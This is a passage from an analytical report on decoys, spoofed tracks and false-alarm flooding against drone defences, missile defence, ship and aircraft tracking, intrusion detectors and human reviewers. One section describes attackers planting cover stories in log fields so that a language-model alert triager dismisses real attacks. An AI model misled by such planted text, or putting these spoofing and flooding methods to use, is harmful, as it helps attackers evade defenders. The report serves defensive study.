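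Russia has also made it more dangerous to ignore a decoy. The Associated Press investigation describes a Russian plan, "Operation False Target", to mix a few armed drones of a new type with unarmed ones. Perepechko's *Russian fake drones “Gerbers” have foreign parts* quotes Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that a Gerbera can carry a warhead, locate air defences by their radio signals and record the strikes of other drones. A drone gathering such information is worth shooting down even when the defenders know it is a decoy.

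The latest version, the Gerbera-2, is no longer mainly a decoy. The Kyiv Independent, again citing Ukrainian military intelligence, reports that it has a 25-kilogram warhead, a range of 1,200 kilometres and a rear-facing camera to detect approaching interceptors. One with a warhead reached the Baltic coast of Poland in September 2026. A defender who correctly identified a drone as a Gerbera would no longer know whether it was safe to let through. A model trained on the unarmed version might do harm if operators held fire because it had labelled a drone "Gerbera".

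Russia has also put decoys on real weapons. It first mounted an R-60, an air-to-air missile, on a Shahed drone in late 2025. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that it has since begun to fit imitations. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says the aim is to frighten off Ukrainian aircraft and attract the attention of interceptor crews. A few real missiles may be enough to make pilots wary of the imitations. The defender identifies the Shahed correctly but misjudges the threat it poses to the aircraft chasing it.

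### Ukraine's own decoys

Ukraine also uses decoys against Russia. In a CNN report in May 2026, a Ukrainian military intelligence commander with the call sign Vector showed journalists how his unit prepares long-range drones. The Public's *The Ukrainian Armed Forces are deploying swarms of drones* quotes him as saying that the unit sends hundreds of decoys, some empty and some armed. According to RBC's *CNN показал базу запуска дальнобойных дронов ВСУ*, a Russian account of the same broadcast, some can appear on radar as missiles. The unit also said that AI-based software lets it work with thousands of drones at once, so the public evidence of AI use here concerns the attacker. Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy* notes that independent verification of battlefield claims is limited.

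Jack Watling of RUSI, a British think tank, estimates that only 5 to 9 per cent of Ukraine's long-range strike weapons get through Russian air defences. *Only 5-9% of Ukraine’s long-range strikes penetrate Russian air defences* (2026), a summary of an Associated Press article that cites him, describes a first wave of cheap drones that makes Russian crews fire and reveal their radars. Missiles and heavier drones then go through the gaps. The article still describes the tactic as successful, because the few weapons that get through can destroy valuable targets such as refineries. It doesn't estimate how many would get through without the first wave, so the decoys' effect can't be measured from this figure.

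There is weak support from the Russian side. Soha's *Ukraine sử dụng UAV giả để lừa hệ thống phòng không Nga* (2026) cites Rybar, a pro-Russian military channel, for the claim that up to 60 per cent of the Ukrainian drones shot down in May 2026 had no warhead. Rybar had little reason to publicise that Russian crews were wasting ammunition, but its figure is unverified and covers only the drones that were hit. If drones without warheads are easier to shoot down than armed ones, the figure overstates their share of the attack.

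Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that the United States has sent Ukraine at least a few old F-16 fighters that can no longer fly, apparently from its aircraft storage base in Arizona, as decoys for the Russian drones that threaten Ukrainian airfields. A real airframe has the right shape and materials, so a classifier working from ordinary photographs would have little to distinguish it from a working fighter. An enemy who watched it for several days might still identify it as a decoy because it never moves, refuels or warms up. The evidence for the delivery is photographs of fuselages being loaded, and there is no report yet of a Russian drone hitting one.

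### The exercise at Zhurihe and China's plans against enemy AI

Decoys have worked well in exercises for decades. Robitaille cites US military studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which camouflage and concealment greatly reduced the number of attacks on correct targets, particularly when combined with decoys. He also describes a 1987 NATO exercise in which a decoy misled a helicopter pilot from 200 metres. China's military has claimed that decoys can make forces and equipment up to 40 per cent more likely to survive. All of these results concern people or targeting in general.

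The closest public account of decoys working against AI comes from Zhurihe, a Chinese training ground in the Gobi Desert. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a night exercise in which the Red Force commander set out dummy guns and what he called "professional stand-ins", which reproduced the signatures of troops and units. The Blue Force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed its fire at these decoys, and Blue appeared to have destroyed Red's artillery. The firing revealed Blue's positions, and more than half of its fire units had been destroyed by the time the controllers stopped the action.

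This is the winning commander's own account, and the exercise's outcome depended on the controllers' judgement of who had hit whom. The account doesn't explain what the AI did. The software may have classified the dummies as guns, or it may only have sorted radar reports and passed them to officers who made the mistake. Even if the software classified them, the dummies may have been good enough to deceive any software with the same sensors. Chinese researchers could separate these explanations by running the recorded sensor data through another classifier and showing it to experienced analysts. If the analysts rejected the dummies and the software did not, the model would be at fault.

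The exercise fits a wider doctrine, which the Chinese military's newspaper set out in a series on "intelligentized" warfare. The series recommends attacking an enemy's AI through its data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. Attacks on data include false or corrupted records, as well as coatings and emitters that give one vehicle the radar, heat or vibration signature of another. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power include physical strikes on data centres and electromagnetic noise meant to occupy the enemy's processors and delay decisions.

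The last of these resembles flooding, but it may be harder than the doctrine implies, since random noise did not slow non-maximum suppression (NMS) in tests by Shapira and colleagues. Noise in a radar or radio receiver could still create many false candidates or hide the real signal, but saturating a radio band does not necessarily overload the computer that processes the signals.

Chinese companies sell some of the equipment this doctrine would need. Defense One mentions inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and devices that generate false target signals. A product list does not show whether this equipment deceives a modern detector.

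The Chinese military also prepares its forces to face decoys. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added real and false targets to its training so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 study proposed a way for underwater drones to ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. Chinese military writers worry that commanders may rely too much on AI, and recommend exercises in which officers must recognise bad advice from the software and overrule it. Such exercises could produce the missing data on how often decoys deceive software and people, but China has not published any such data.

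### The argument over missile defence

The longest public argument about telling decoys from real targets concerns ballistic missiles. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and its warhead spends most of that time coasting through space. The main US defence against such missiles, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, tries to hit the warhead there. Each interceptor carries a kill vehicle, which finds the warhead with an infrared sensor and collides with it.

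Decoys work well in space because there is no air to slow them. A balloon and a heavy warhead released at the same speed follow the same path, so a sensor cannot tell them apart by motion alone. They separate only when they re-enter the atmosphere and air slows the balloon more, which is too late for an interceptor designed to work in space.

In *Countermeasures* (2000), a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues argued that any country able to build a long-range missile could also defeat the planned US national missile defence. One method they analysed was anti-simulation, in which the attacker disguises the warhead as a decoy, for instance by hiding it in one of many balloons. The usual approach is to make a decoy look like a warhead, which requires a good copy.

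An attacker can reduce the total variation distance between the sensor measurements of the warhead and those of the decoys by changing how either looks to the sensors. If the sensors cannot distinguish the balloon holding the warhead from the empty ones, the defender has to hit every balloon or guess. With one warhead among 20 identical objects and four interceptors that never miss, the chance of stopping the warhead is 20 per cent. Three missiles, each releasing 20 such objects, would present 60 objects, more than the 44 interceptors the United States has in Alaska and California.

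Pentagon officials replied that they had designed the first version for simple threats and would improve it as the threats developed. They also argued that countermeasures that look simple on paper are hard to make work. That point has some force, because a new nuclear power would have to test its decoys in space, where others could observe them. But US intelligence agencies had judged in 1999 that countries such as North Korea could have simple countermeasures, including balloon decoys, by the time they flight-tested their missiles. In June 2000, a Pentagon-appointed expert panel led by retired general Larry Welch warned that more advanced decoys would make it harder to tell warheads from decoys.

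Flight tests have not settled whether missile defences can tell warheads from decoys. In two tests, in 1997 and 1998, sensors flew past a mock warhead and a group of decoys without trying to hit anything. The US General Accounting Office (2002) found in *Missile Defense* that the sensor in the first test had not cooled properly and had often detected objects that did not exist. The first attempts to hit a mock warhead used a single decoy, a large balloon that looked very different from the warhead in infrared, and the kill vehicle had advance information about what to expect. A successful test in March 2002 used three balloons.

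In these openly described tests, the attacker did not disguise the warhead as a decoy. The tests show that a kill vehicle can choose correctly between objects that look different when it is given data on the differences beforehand. The critics were talking about objects that look alike, so both sides could be right about different threats. The Missile Defense Agency classified the details of its decoys from 2002, so outsiders can no longer judge how difficult later tests were. The agency did disclose that the decoys in a December 2008 test failed to deploy.

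A test in March 2019 used two interceptors against one missile. The first hit the mock warhead. According to the US Missile Defense Agency, the second examined the remaining objects, found no other warhead and hit the most threatening object it could identify. The software always had to choose a target, like a classifier that has to choose a label because it has no "none of these" option. This was sensible here because an interceptor in flight has no other use. But it means that hitting an object is not evidence that the software can tell warheads from decoys.

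A quarter of a century after *Countermeasures*, the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) took up the same question for an attack by a small number of North Korean missiles. It concluded that a reliable defence against even this limited threat remains very difficult, partly because of decoys and other countermeasures. By then the Missile Defense Agency had built the Long Range Discrimination Radar, a large radar in Alaska, to help distinguish warheads from other objects. A radar with finer resolution can make the measurements of warheads and decoys easier to tell apart, as long as the attacker has left some difference for it to measure.

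### Learned classifiers in combat

The dispute over missile defence is mainly about what the sensors can measure, and better machine learning would not resolve it. Battlefield decoys usually resemble real targets less closely, so the quality of the model matters more. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes Ukraine's large-scale use of semi-autonomous, AI-enabled drones against Russian supply convoys since late 2025. Dummy lorries would be an obvious response, but the article reports no results with decoys.

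Maurin, whose company makes decoys, also fought in Ukraine. In January 2025, at a command post near Pokrovsk, he pretended over the radio to be in a trench that either side might have held. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person leaving a bunker to check the trench. From this, the Ukrainians learned that Russian troops held it. The false call drew a response from people, not from a machine-learning system.

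He proposes that armies also aim such deceptions at automated sensing and classification. A decoy might give the software a false picture, or it might take up some of an analyst's attention or a classifier's capacity before the software rejects it. He calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and points out that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known false signature.

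Published accounts of Ukraine's air war describe radars, guns, interceptor crews and commanders, but they rarely report whether a decision involved a learned classifier. Robitaille writes that AI-powered image recognition keeps getting better at telling real equipment from decoys, but he relies on technical and trade publications and gives no error rates from combat.

Video of a drone hitting a dummy vehicle would not be enough to show that a classifier had failed. In many drones, a pilot selects the target and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it during the last part of the flight, so the decoy would have deceived the pilot before the software took over. Showing that a classifier had failed would require its published output for the object from before the strike, later proof that the object was a dummy, and confirmation that no person had chosen it. Showing that decoys had saturated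 a system would require records of its queue or processing time, and of real targets it missed during the delay.

Armies have good reasons to keep these records secret, because publishing them could reveal a weakness in their own classifiers or prompt an enemy to retrain its classifiers against their decoys. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that classifiers resist decoys. Maurin's statement that he has not observed a success deserves some weight, because a company that sells decoys has more reason than an army to publicise one.

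## The record from ship, aircraft, drone and network monitoring

Civilian monitoring leaves a more open record than war does. Companies and volunteers archive the positions that ships and aircraft broadcast, so outsiders can compare a suspicious track with a satellite image taken at the same time. The record in network security is older, since programmers were already writing tools to flood intrusion detectors in 2001.

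### Why anyone can broadcast a false track

Ships of more than 300 gross tons and all passenger ships must carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio that repeatedly broadcasts the ship's identity number, position, speed and course. Aircraft broadcast similar messages through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), and many drones do so through Remote ID. Everyone nearby has to be able to read these messages, and the basic versions contain no proof of who sent them, so a receiver puts an object on the map whenever it gets a correctly formatted message.

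A false track is a synthetic signature, but it is much easier to create than a false radar echo. The message already includes what the object is and where it is, so the false object enters the pipeline at the tracker and the attacker doesn't have to deceive a detector.

In 2012, Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon showed in a laboratory that an ADS-B receiver would display an aircraft that did not exist. Hobbyists have since published software that creates ghost drones for Remote ID receivers. *Phantom Ships Expose Weakness in AIS Vessel-Tracking System* (Arnsdorf, 2013) describes ghost ships created by the security company Trend Micro, including a tugboat that appeared to travel from the Mississippi to a lake in Dallas in two minutes. These demonstrations show that receivers accept false signals, but they do not show how an air traffic controller with radar would respond to one.

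### Warships that were somewhere else

In February 2021, nine Swedish navy ships appeared on AIS near Karlskrona, apparently on manoeuvres, but the navy said the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, a maritime analyst, found a pattern in the false messages that genuine ones lacked, and searched a global archive for it. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* reports that nearly 100 naval vessels, most from the United States and Europe, had track segments with this pattern between August 2020 and July 2021.

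Bergman compared the tracks of 15 of these ships, from seven countries, with satellite images. None of the images showed a ship where the suspicious track placed it. Images taken during the same ships' normal broadcasts always showed the ship in its reported position. In one case, AIS tracks placed the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships off Ireland, but the satellite image showed none of them. Many of the other tracks had no image from the right time, so the figure of nearly 100 depends on how reliably the message pattern identifies a false track.

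Nobody has established who created the false ship tracks. Several showed NATO warships inside Russian territorial waters, which would be more useful for a political accusation than for overloading anyone monitoring ship traffic. In June 2021, false tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing from Odesa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a webcam showed it still in port in Odesa.

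### Real ships and aircraft with false data

In more recent cases, a real vessel usually sends the false data. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that at least 12 sanctioned Russian tankers broadcast false positions in the Black Sea, probably to avoid Ukrainian attacks. Six of them appeared in two places at once. On 27 August, the tanker Pirop appeared both near the Bosphorus and about 800 kilometres away. A defender can easily see that one of the two positions is false, but needs other evidence to know which.

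*Philippines accuses Chinese vessel of spoofing location in northern waters* (Lema, 2026) describes a survey ship whose AIS track went from the coast of China to Papua New Guinea and then to the northern Philippines, faster than any ship could travel. A large Chinese military drone made at least 23 flights while broadcasting other aircraft's registration numbers, according to a Reuters analysis relayed in tportal's *Ovakvo nešto još nismo vidjeli*. It usually posed as a Belarusian cargo aircraft, once while the real one was also flying. Radar would confirm that an aircraft was there, so a defender who removed only tracks with no aircraft behind them would accept this one.

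### Ships displaced by interference

Interference with satellite navigation affects far more ships. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, so the ship's receiver can't calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position without any sign of a fault. The ship's AIS then broadcasts that position, and the crew may be as misled as anyone tracking the ship. Press reports and company analyses often call both "jamming".

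Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched about ten weeks of AIS data from over 367,000 vessels for areas where many ships showed impossible movements at the same time. They found 31 hotspots and strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22 of them. One hotspot was in the Red Sea, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground months later after its navigation system gave a false position.

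Displaced positions also produce records of events that never happened. PortNews' *Windward flags 1.24m false ship-to-ship meetings in bunker compliance warning* (2026) reports figures from Windward, a company that sells maritime intelligence. In August 2026, 393 of the 642 passages that AIS recorded through the Strait of Hormuz had not taken place, so the record's precision was 39 per cent. In the second quarter, interference created 1.24 million false meetings between ships. Inspectors look for such meetings because tankers use them to transfer sanctioned oil. The false meetings would flood inspectors whether or not anyone intended that, since checking them all at the airfield reviewer's 30 seconds per alarm would take about 114 hours a day, or 14 people on eight-hour shifts.

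False AIS tracks may also create unnecessary checks for compliance staff in the Baltic. Kuehne+Nagel's *AIS Spoofing surges in Baltic and Barents Seas* describes ships at Polish ports whose tracks jump to Kaliningrad, so they may appear to have visited a Russian port.

### What each filter catches

A false track may show a ship that doesn't exist, a real ship that deliberately broadcasts a false position, or a real ship whose receiver is picking up false positioning signals. Few filters work against all three.

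| Check | Invented ship | Ship that falsifies its own position | Ships displaced by interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible speed and route | Misses a realistic track | Catches a jump, misses a realistic track | Catches large displacements |
| Same error on many ships | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Signal timing | Works where several receivers pick up the signal | Same | Same |
| Satellite image | Works if a satellite passes in time | Same | Same |
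| Digital signature | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |

Raymaker and colleagues' program predicts each ship's next position from its speed and course. It flags a report if the position is on land, implies a speed above 60 knots, or is more than 5 kilometres from the prediction. A single flagged report is weak evidence, because 36 per cent of vessels had at least one position more than 5 kilometres from the prediction before the researchers cleaned the data. The program therefore requires 70 per cent of the reports in a 30-minute window to be flagged, and then looks for nearby ships with the same problem.

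These requirements reduce false alarms but also cause the method to miss brief incidents. Kuehne+Nagel's *Fragility of AIS underscored in mass disruption incident* describes hundreds of ships from around the world that appeared in the Baltic for about ten minutes one November. A ten-minute jump would not fill enough of the window, and neither would a tanker that jumps once to a false position at sea and stays there. ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026) reports a vendor's count of 280,123 spoofing incidents, 70 per cent of which involved a fixed false position. Raymaker and colleagues deliberately left single-ship falsification outside the scope of their method.

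Their precision is unknown, because the data contain only the positions that ships reported. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) used a similar two-stage filter and found that data gaps and jumps back to port could still pass it in busy areas. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) proposes separating out transmission faults and faults on single ships before looking for interference. It also examines broadcast interruptions, because a jammed ship may report no position.

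A ship's reported heading can also help reveal a false track. In March 2026, ships off the United Arab Emirates appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports that MarineTraffic, a tracking company, identified the tracks as false partly because they did not match the reported headings. The heading usually comes from a compass, so false satellite signals do not change it. But someone who invents the whole message can include a heading that matches the false track.

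Data from receivers on land can help expose false AIS positions because the sender does not fully control it. A shore antenna normally picks up AIS signals from at most about 60 miles away. Global Fishing Watch first noticed invented tracks when shore antennas seemed to have received signals from sailing boats hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic. The boats came from a website that ran simulated races. One of the false warship positions, near Kiel, supposedly reached a receiver more than 300 miles away in Poland. But nearby stations reported other false positions, which a range check would not have caught.

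With several receivers, the defender can also compare arrival times:

difference in distance = speed of light × difference in arrival time

If an aircraft reports a position equally far from two receivers but its signal reaches one of them 100 microseconds earlier, the transmitter is 30 kilometres closer to that one. Comparing arrival times requires accurate clocks and receivers with overlapping coverage, which Raymaker and colleagues say is not available at sea. It also fails if someone sends false data to a tracking website over the internet with invented arrival times.

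A satellite image is the most direct check, but it is slow. The European Sentinel-1 radar satellites image a given place in Europe about every other day and reliably detect ships longer than 50 metres, so a false track lasting 12 hours has roughly a one-in-four chance of coinciding with a pass. Global Fishing Watch has automated the comparison for ships over 80 metres and looks for those the radar repeatedly fails to find. This exposed four tankers broadcasting false tracks. The method suits sanctions inspectors, who can wait for several images, better than a navy that has to respond within the hour.

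Software can also learn what normal traffic looks like and flag unusual tracks. But Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* reports that false data often mimic normal sailing patterns, and the software can find little unusual in such tracks. Most ships also send true data, so if the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 102,075 vessels in the Pole Star data, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

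Digital signatures would stop most outsiders from faking a track for HMS Defender or using a cargo aircraft's identity. But the crews of the Russian tankers could still sign false positions, and a ship with a spoofed receiver would also sign the wrong position.

### Stick, Snot and squealing

Network administrators faced deliberate floods of false alarms two decades earlier. Snort, a free intrusion detector, compares network packets with a list of attack signatures and raises an alarm when one matches. Anyone who reads the list knows which packets will trigger an alarm. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, built a tool that could trigger almost every signature in Snort's rule files, several hundred alarms. They called the technique "squealing".

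Other programmers had independently written similar tools, including Snot and Stick. Stick produced 450 apparent attacks from random addresses in two seconds. Its developer explains in *Fun with Packets* that organisations hire just enough people to handle a normal number of alarms. *SherAgent* (2026), a study of attack investigation, found that an analyst today needs 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert. At that rate, investigating all 450 apparent attacks would take one person 75 to 150 hours.

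Nobody would investigate 450 simultaneous alarms one by one. Patton and colleagues expected competent administrators to recognise a Stick attack, and thought a less conspicuous use of false alarms was more dangerous. An attacker could repeat one harmless activity until the administrator marked it as a false positive, then use the same activity in a real attack. This is the same loss of trust described at the start, but limited to one type of alarm.

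The main remedy was to track connection state. Most internet services use TCP, a protocol in which two computers exchange three messages, called a handshake, before they send data. Snort examined each packet separately, so a single forged packet could trigger an alarm even when no connection existed. A detector that records handshakes can ignore that packet. The attacker can't easily complete the handshake from a forged address, because the reply goes to the computer that actually uses that address.

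Patton and colleagues noted that checking connection state works less well for protocols such as UDP, which have no handshake. An attacker who controls real computers can also complete genuine connections, although this reveals the computers' addresses and limits how many sources the flood can use. In *Fun with Packets*, Stick's developer mentions two detectors that checked the state first but missed many other attacks, though he presents this as his opinion rather than the result of a fair test.

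### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Security analysts still describe heavy alert loads even when nobody is deliberately flooding them. Yang, Iyer and Wang obtained 115 million alerts that one operations centre had collected over four years. The centre knew of 11 successful attacks in the overlapping period, or about one for every ten million alerts.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven operations centres for *99% False Positives* (2022). Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measured rate. Another respondent said that 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate. The researchers recruited through managers they could reach, so the sample may not be typical. They also cite an earlier study in which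 analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem.

Part of the disagreement comes from the term. The interviewees distinguished false alarms, in which nothing relevant happened, from "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly matched a rule but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. Most of the lead analyst's 99 per cent were benign triggers. Better matching would not remove them, just as a perfect detector would still report an empty drone. To recognise them, the analyst needs information about the customer's business that is not in the packet.

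### Language models as the first reviewer

Many centres now want software to close the obvious false alarms before a person sees them. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one such system, AACT, which learns from analysts' past decisions. Learning this way may make the quiet form of squealing more effective, because if an attacker persuades analysts to dismiss an activity repeatedly, the model may learn to dismiss it too.

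A language model can remove a large share of false alarms but also discard too many real ones. In a simulated company network, Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found that a language model removed 90 per cent of the false positives it was given, but also 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) argues that a model's ability to sort alerts depends on how its reasoning is organised. The paper presents ALERT-BENCH, a test in which an agent starts from one alert and searches a live security-monitoring system for evidence before deciding whether to pass the alert on.

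Neither study reports a deliberate flood of false alarms, but Canale's rates suggest when such a model would help. Suppose analysts can review 200 alarms a day, and a normal day brings 100 false alarms and ten attacks. Without the model they see all ten attacks, and with it about six. If an attacker adds 1,500 false alarms and the analysts choose at random, they see about one attack without the model and still about six with it. The model begins to help between 290 and 360 alarms a day. A centre could therefore switch it on only when alarms reach that level, but an attacker could then control when it is on by adding false alarms.

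Attackers can also influence the model through logs, which record text that outsiders choose, such as file names. Canale found that cover stories in these fields made the model dismiss more attacks. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which studies fake cloud resources that defenders set up to attract intruders, notes the same danger. It also reports that the cost of a language-model investigation grows with the number of times intruders touch these resources, so an intruder could presumably raise this cost on purpose.

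Canale's remedy is a fixed policy that sends the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close others only when it is very confident. The complete system kept 61 per cent of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day. It detected only 17 per cent of attacks of the types that Canale had held back from tuning. The policy is also vulnerable to flooding, because false alarms that look risky enough would go straight to the analysts. High-scoring phantoms defeat a cap on detections in a similar way.

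In the same simulation, combining evidence before raising an alarm worked better than judging single events. Simple signatures found 73 per cent of attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 false positives a day, they found 1 per cent. A method that combined weak signals about linked people, devices and services found 71 per cent with no more than ten false positives a day. The simulated network recorded every layer and every link between them, which real networks seldom do. On one set of real login records, Canale's systems found intruders within the limit only once.

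### Which remedies work on physical sensors

Requiring a completed connection is like requiring a steady track or a second sensor's confirmation before an alarm. At the airfield, such a rule would filter out ghost drones that exist only in Remote ID messages, because they return no radar echo and make no sound, but it would not filter out an empty drone that flies steadily towards the runway.

At the airfield, authentication could identify only drones that cooperate. A network can reject every message without a valid signature because legitimate senders can supply one. The airfield could ask friendly drones to identify themselves and remove those that do from the review queue. Enemy drones, armed or unarmed, and gulls would not answer, so the reviewer would still have to examine everything that did not respond.

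Unlike forged packets, each physical decoy costs money. At the $10,000 per drone assumed earlier, 450 decoys, one for each of Stick's alarms, would cost $4.5 million. But an analyst can examine a few of those alarms and close the rest together, while air defenders can't dismiss the remaining drones after checking a few, because one may carry a warhead. Air defenders also have less time, since a drone two kilometres from the airfield arrives in 100 seconds, whereas an analyst can return to the log the next day and still find the intruder.

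## Experiments on human review of false alarms

At the airfield, a person reviews every alarm before the post fires an interceptor or closes the runway. Flooding the post with false alarms can still succeed. If alarms arrive too quickly, the reviewer reaches the real threats too late. If most alarms are false, the reviewer may take longer to act on a real one or may dismiss it. A hurried reviewer may also accept whatever the software reports, so the review doesn't change the result. Extra staff would give reviewers more time, but would not necessarily help those who no longer expect a real threat.

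### People miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a target, such as a tool, in pictures made of overlapping photographs. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of images that contain a target. For a reviewer who sees only alarms, prevalence is the same as the detector's precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and decoys reduce it.

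In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, observers wanted more evidence before reporting one. This threshold, called the criterion, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other objects, showed no reliable change. The average may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

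The criterion rose further when observers learned after each image whether they had been right. A reviewer who soon hears that the last ten alarms were decoys may therefore dismiss more of the next ten. Caruso and colleagues also describe an opposite effect. When people classify one object at a time without feedback, they apply a category more loosely as its members become rare. An airfield reviewer who judges single clips and never learns the outcome might accept more decoys as threats, which would waste interceptors rather than let weapons through.

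A simple model shows how much the first effect could matter. Suppose the evidence for harmless alarms follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence for real threats follows the same curve two units higher. A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should move the threshold up from the midpoint by:

shift = ln((1 − p) / p) / 2

Here p is the share of alarms that are real threats. In the earlier worked example, decoys reduced p from 32 to 15 per cent, which would raise the reviewers' miss rate from 27 to 45 per cent. Without decoys, the reviewers would recognise about 35 of the night's 47.5 flagged threats. With decoys, they would have time to look at only 23 of them and would recognise about 13.

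Real people seem to adjust to prevalence less than an ideal reviewer would. An ideal reviewer who made 7 per cent errors of each kind at 50 per cent prevalence would miss about half the targets at 1 per cent, whereas Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 30 per cent. Most of the experiments also used a prevalence of 2 to 5 per cent, so they provide little evidence about 15 per cent. But the model leaves out the resemblance between decoys and targets, which would lower the reviewer's sensitivity as well.

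The reviewer can compensate by treating a miss as worse than a false alarm. If a miss counts as ten times as bad, the miss rate in the same model rises only from 4 to 10 per cent. The reviewer would then pass 24 per cent of the false alarms under attack to the next stage, instead of 3 per cent.

Experts also miss rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work. The radiologists missed cancers even though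 the images came with marks from computer-aided detection software.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study and that no patient's treatment depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there.

How often each type of target appears matters, as well as the total number of targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, uses data from a baggage-screening game in which 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players found these items only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In *How did I miss that?*,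 a laboratory study of search errors in radiology, observers missed 5 per cent of one kind of target and 37.5 per cent of another that was a quarter as common. The rarer kind was also harder to find, which explains part of the gap, but the gap was smaller when both kinds were equally common. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports the same pattern when people monitor a display without a break. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of familiar drones may therefore overlook the first example of a new type.

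### When false alarms slow people down

People may also stop responding to a warning system that is often wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984), an early book of experiments on the effect, includes attempts to restore a warning's credibility by explaining why earlier alarms were false.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured the effect with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge and pressing a key when its value left a permitted range. Three of the four groups had an automatic aid that spoke when it detected a failure, and the researchers told them what kind of error to expect from it. After practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure.

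| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Failures missed by the aid | Mean response time | Student's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Students with the aid that gave false alarms did worse on the gauge than students with no aid. They agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge, but also accepted 35 per cent of the false ones. Their review therefore raised precision from 56 per cent to about 77 per cent, but slowed their responses.

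The false alarms also harmed the joystick task, even before any alarm had sounded in a trial. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge while it was silent, but they kept looking at it. Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent, obvious errors made the students distrust the aid in general. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, had earlier reported similar behavior in simulated drone flights. Eye tracking showed that pilots who received many false alarms spent more time looking at the instruments the alarms monitored and less on their other tasks.

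This kind of distrust reduces review capacity. If extra checking increased the airfield reviewer's time per alarm from 30 to 36 seconds, the mean delay at 90 alarms an hour would rise from two minutes to six.

### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

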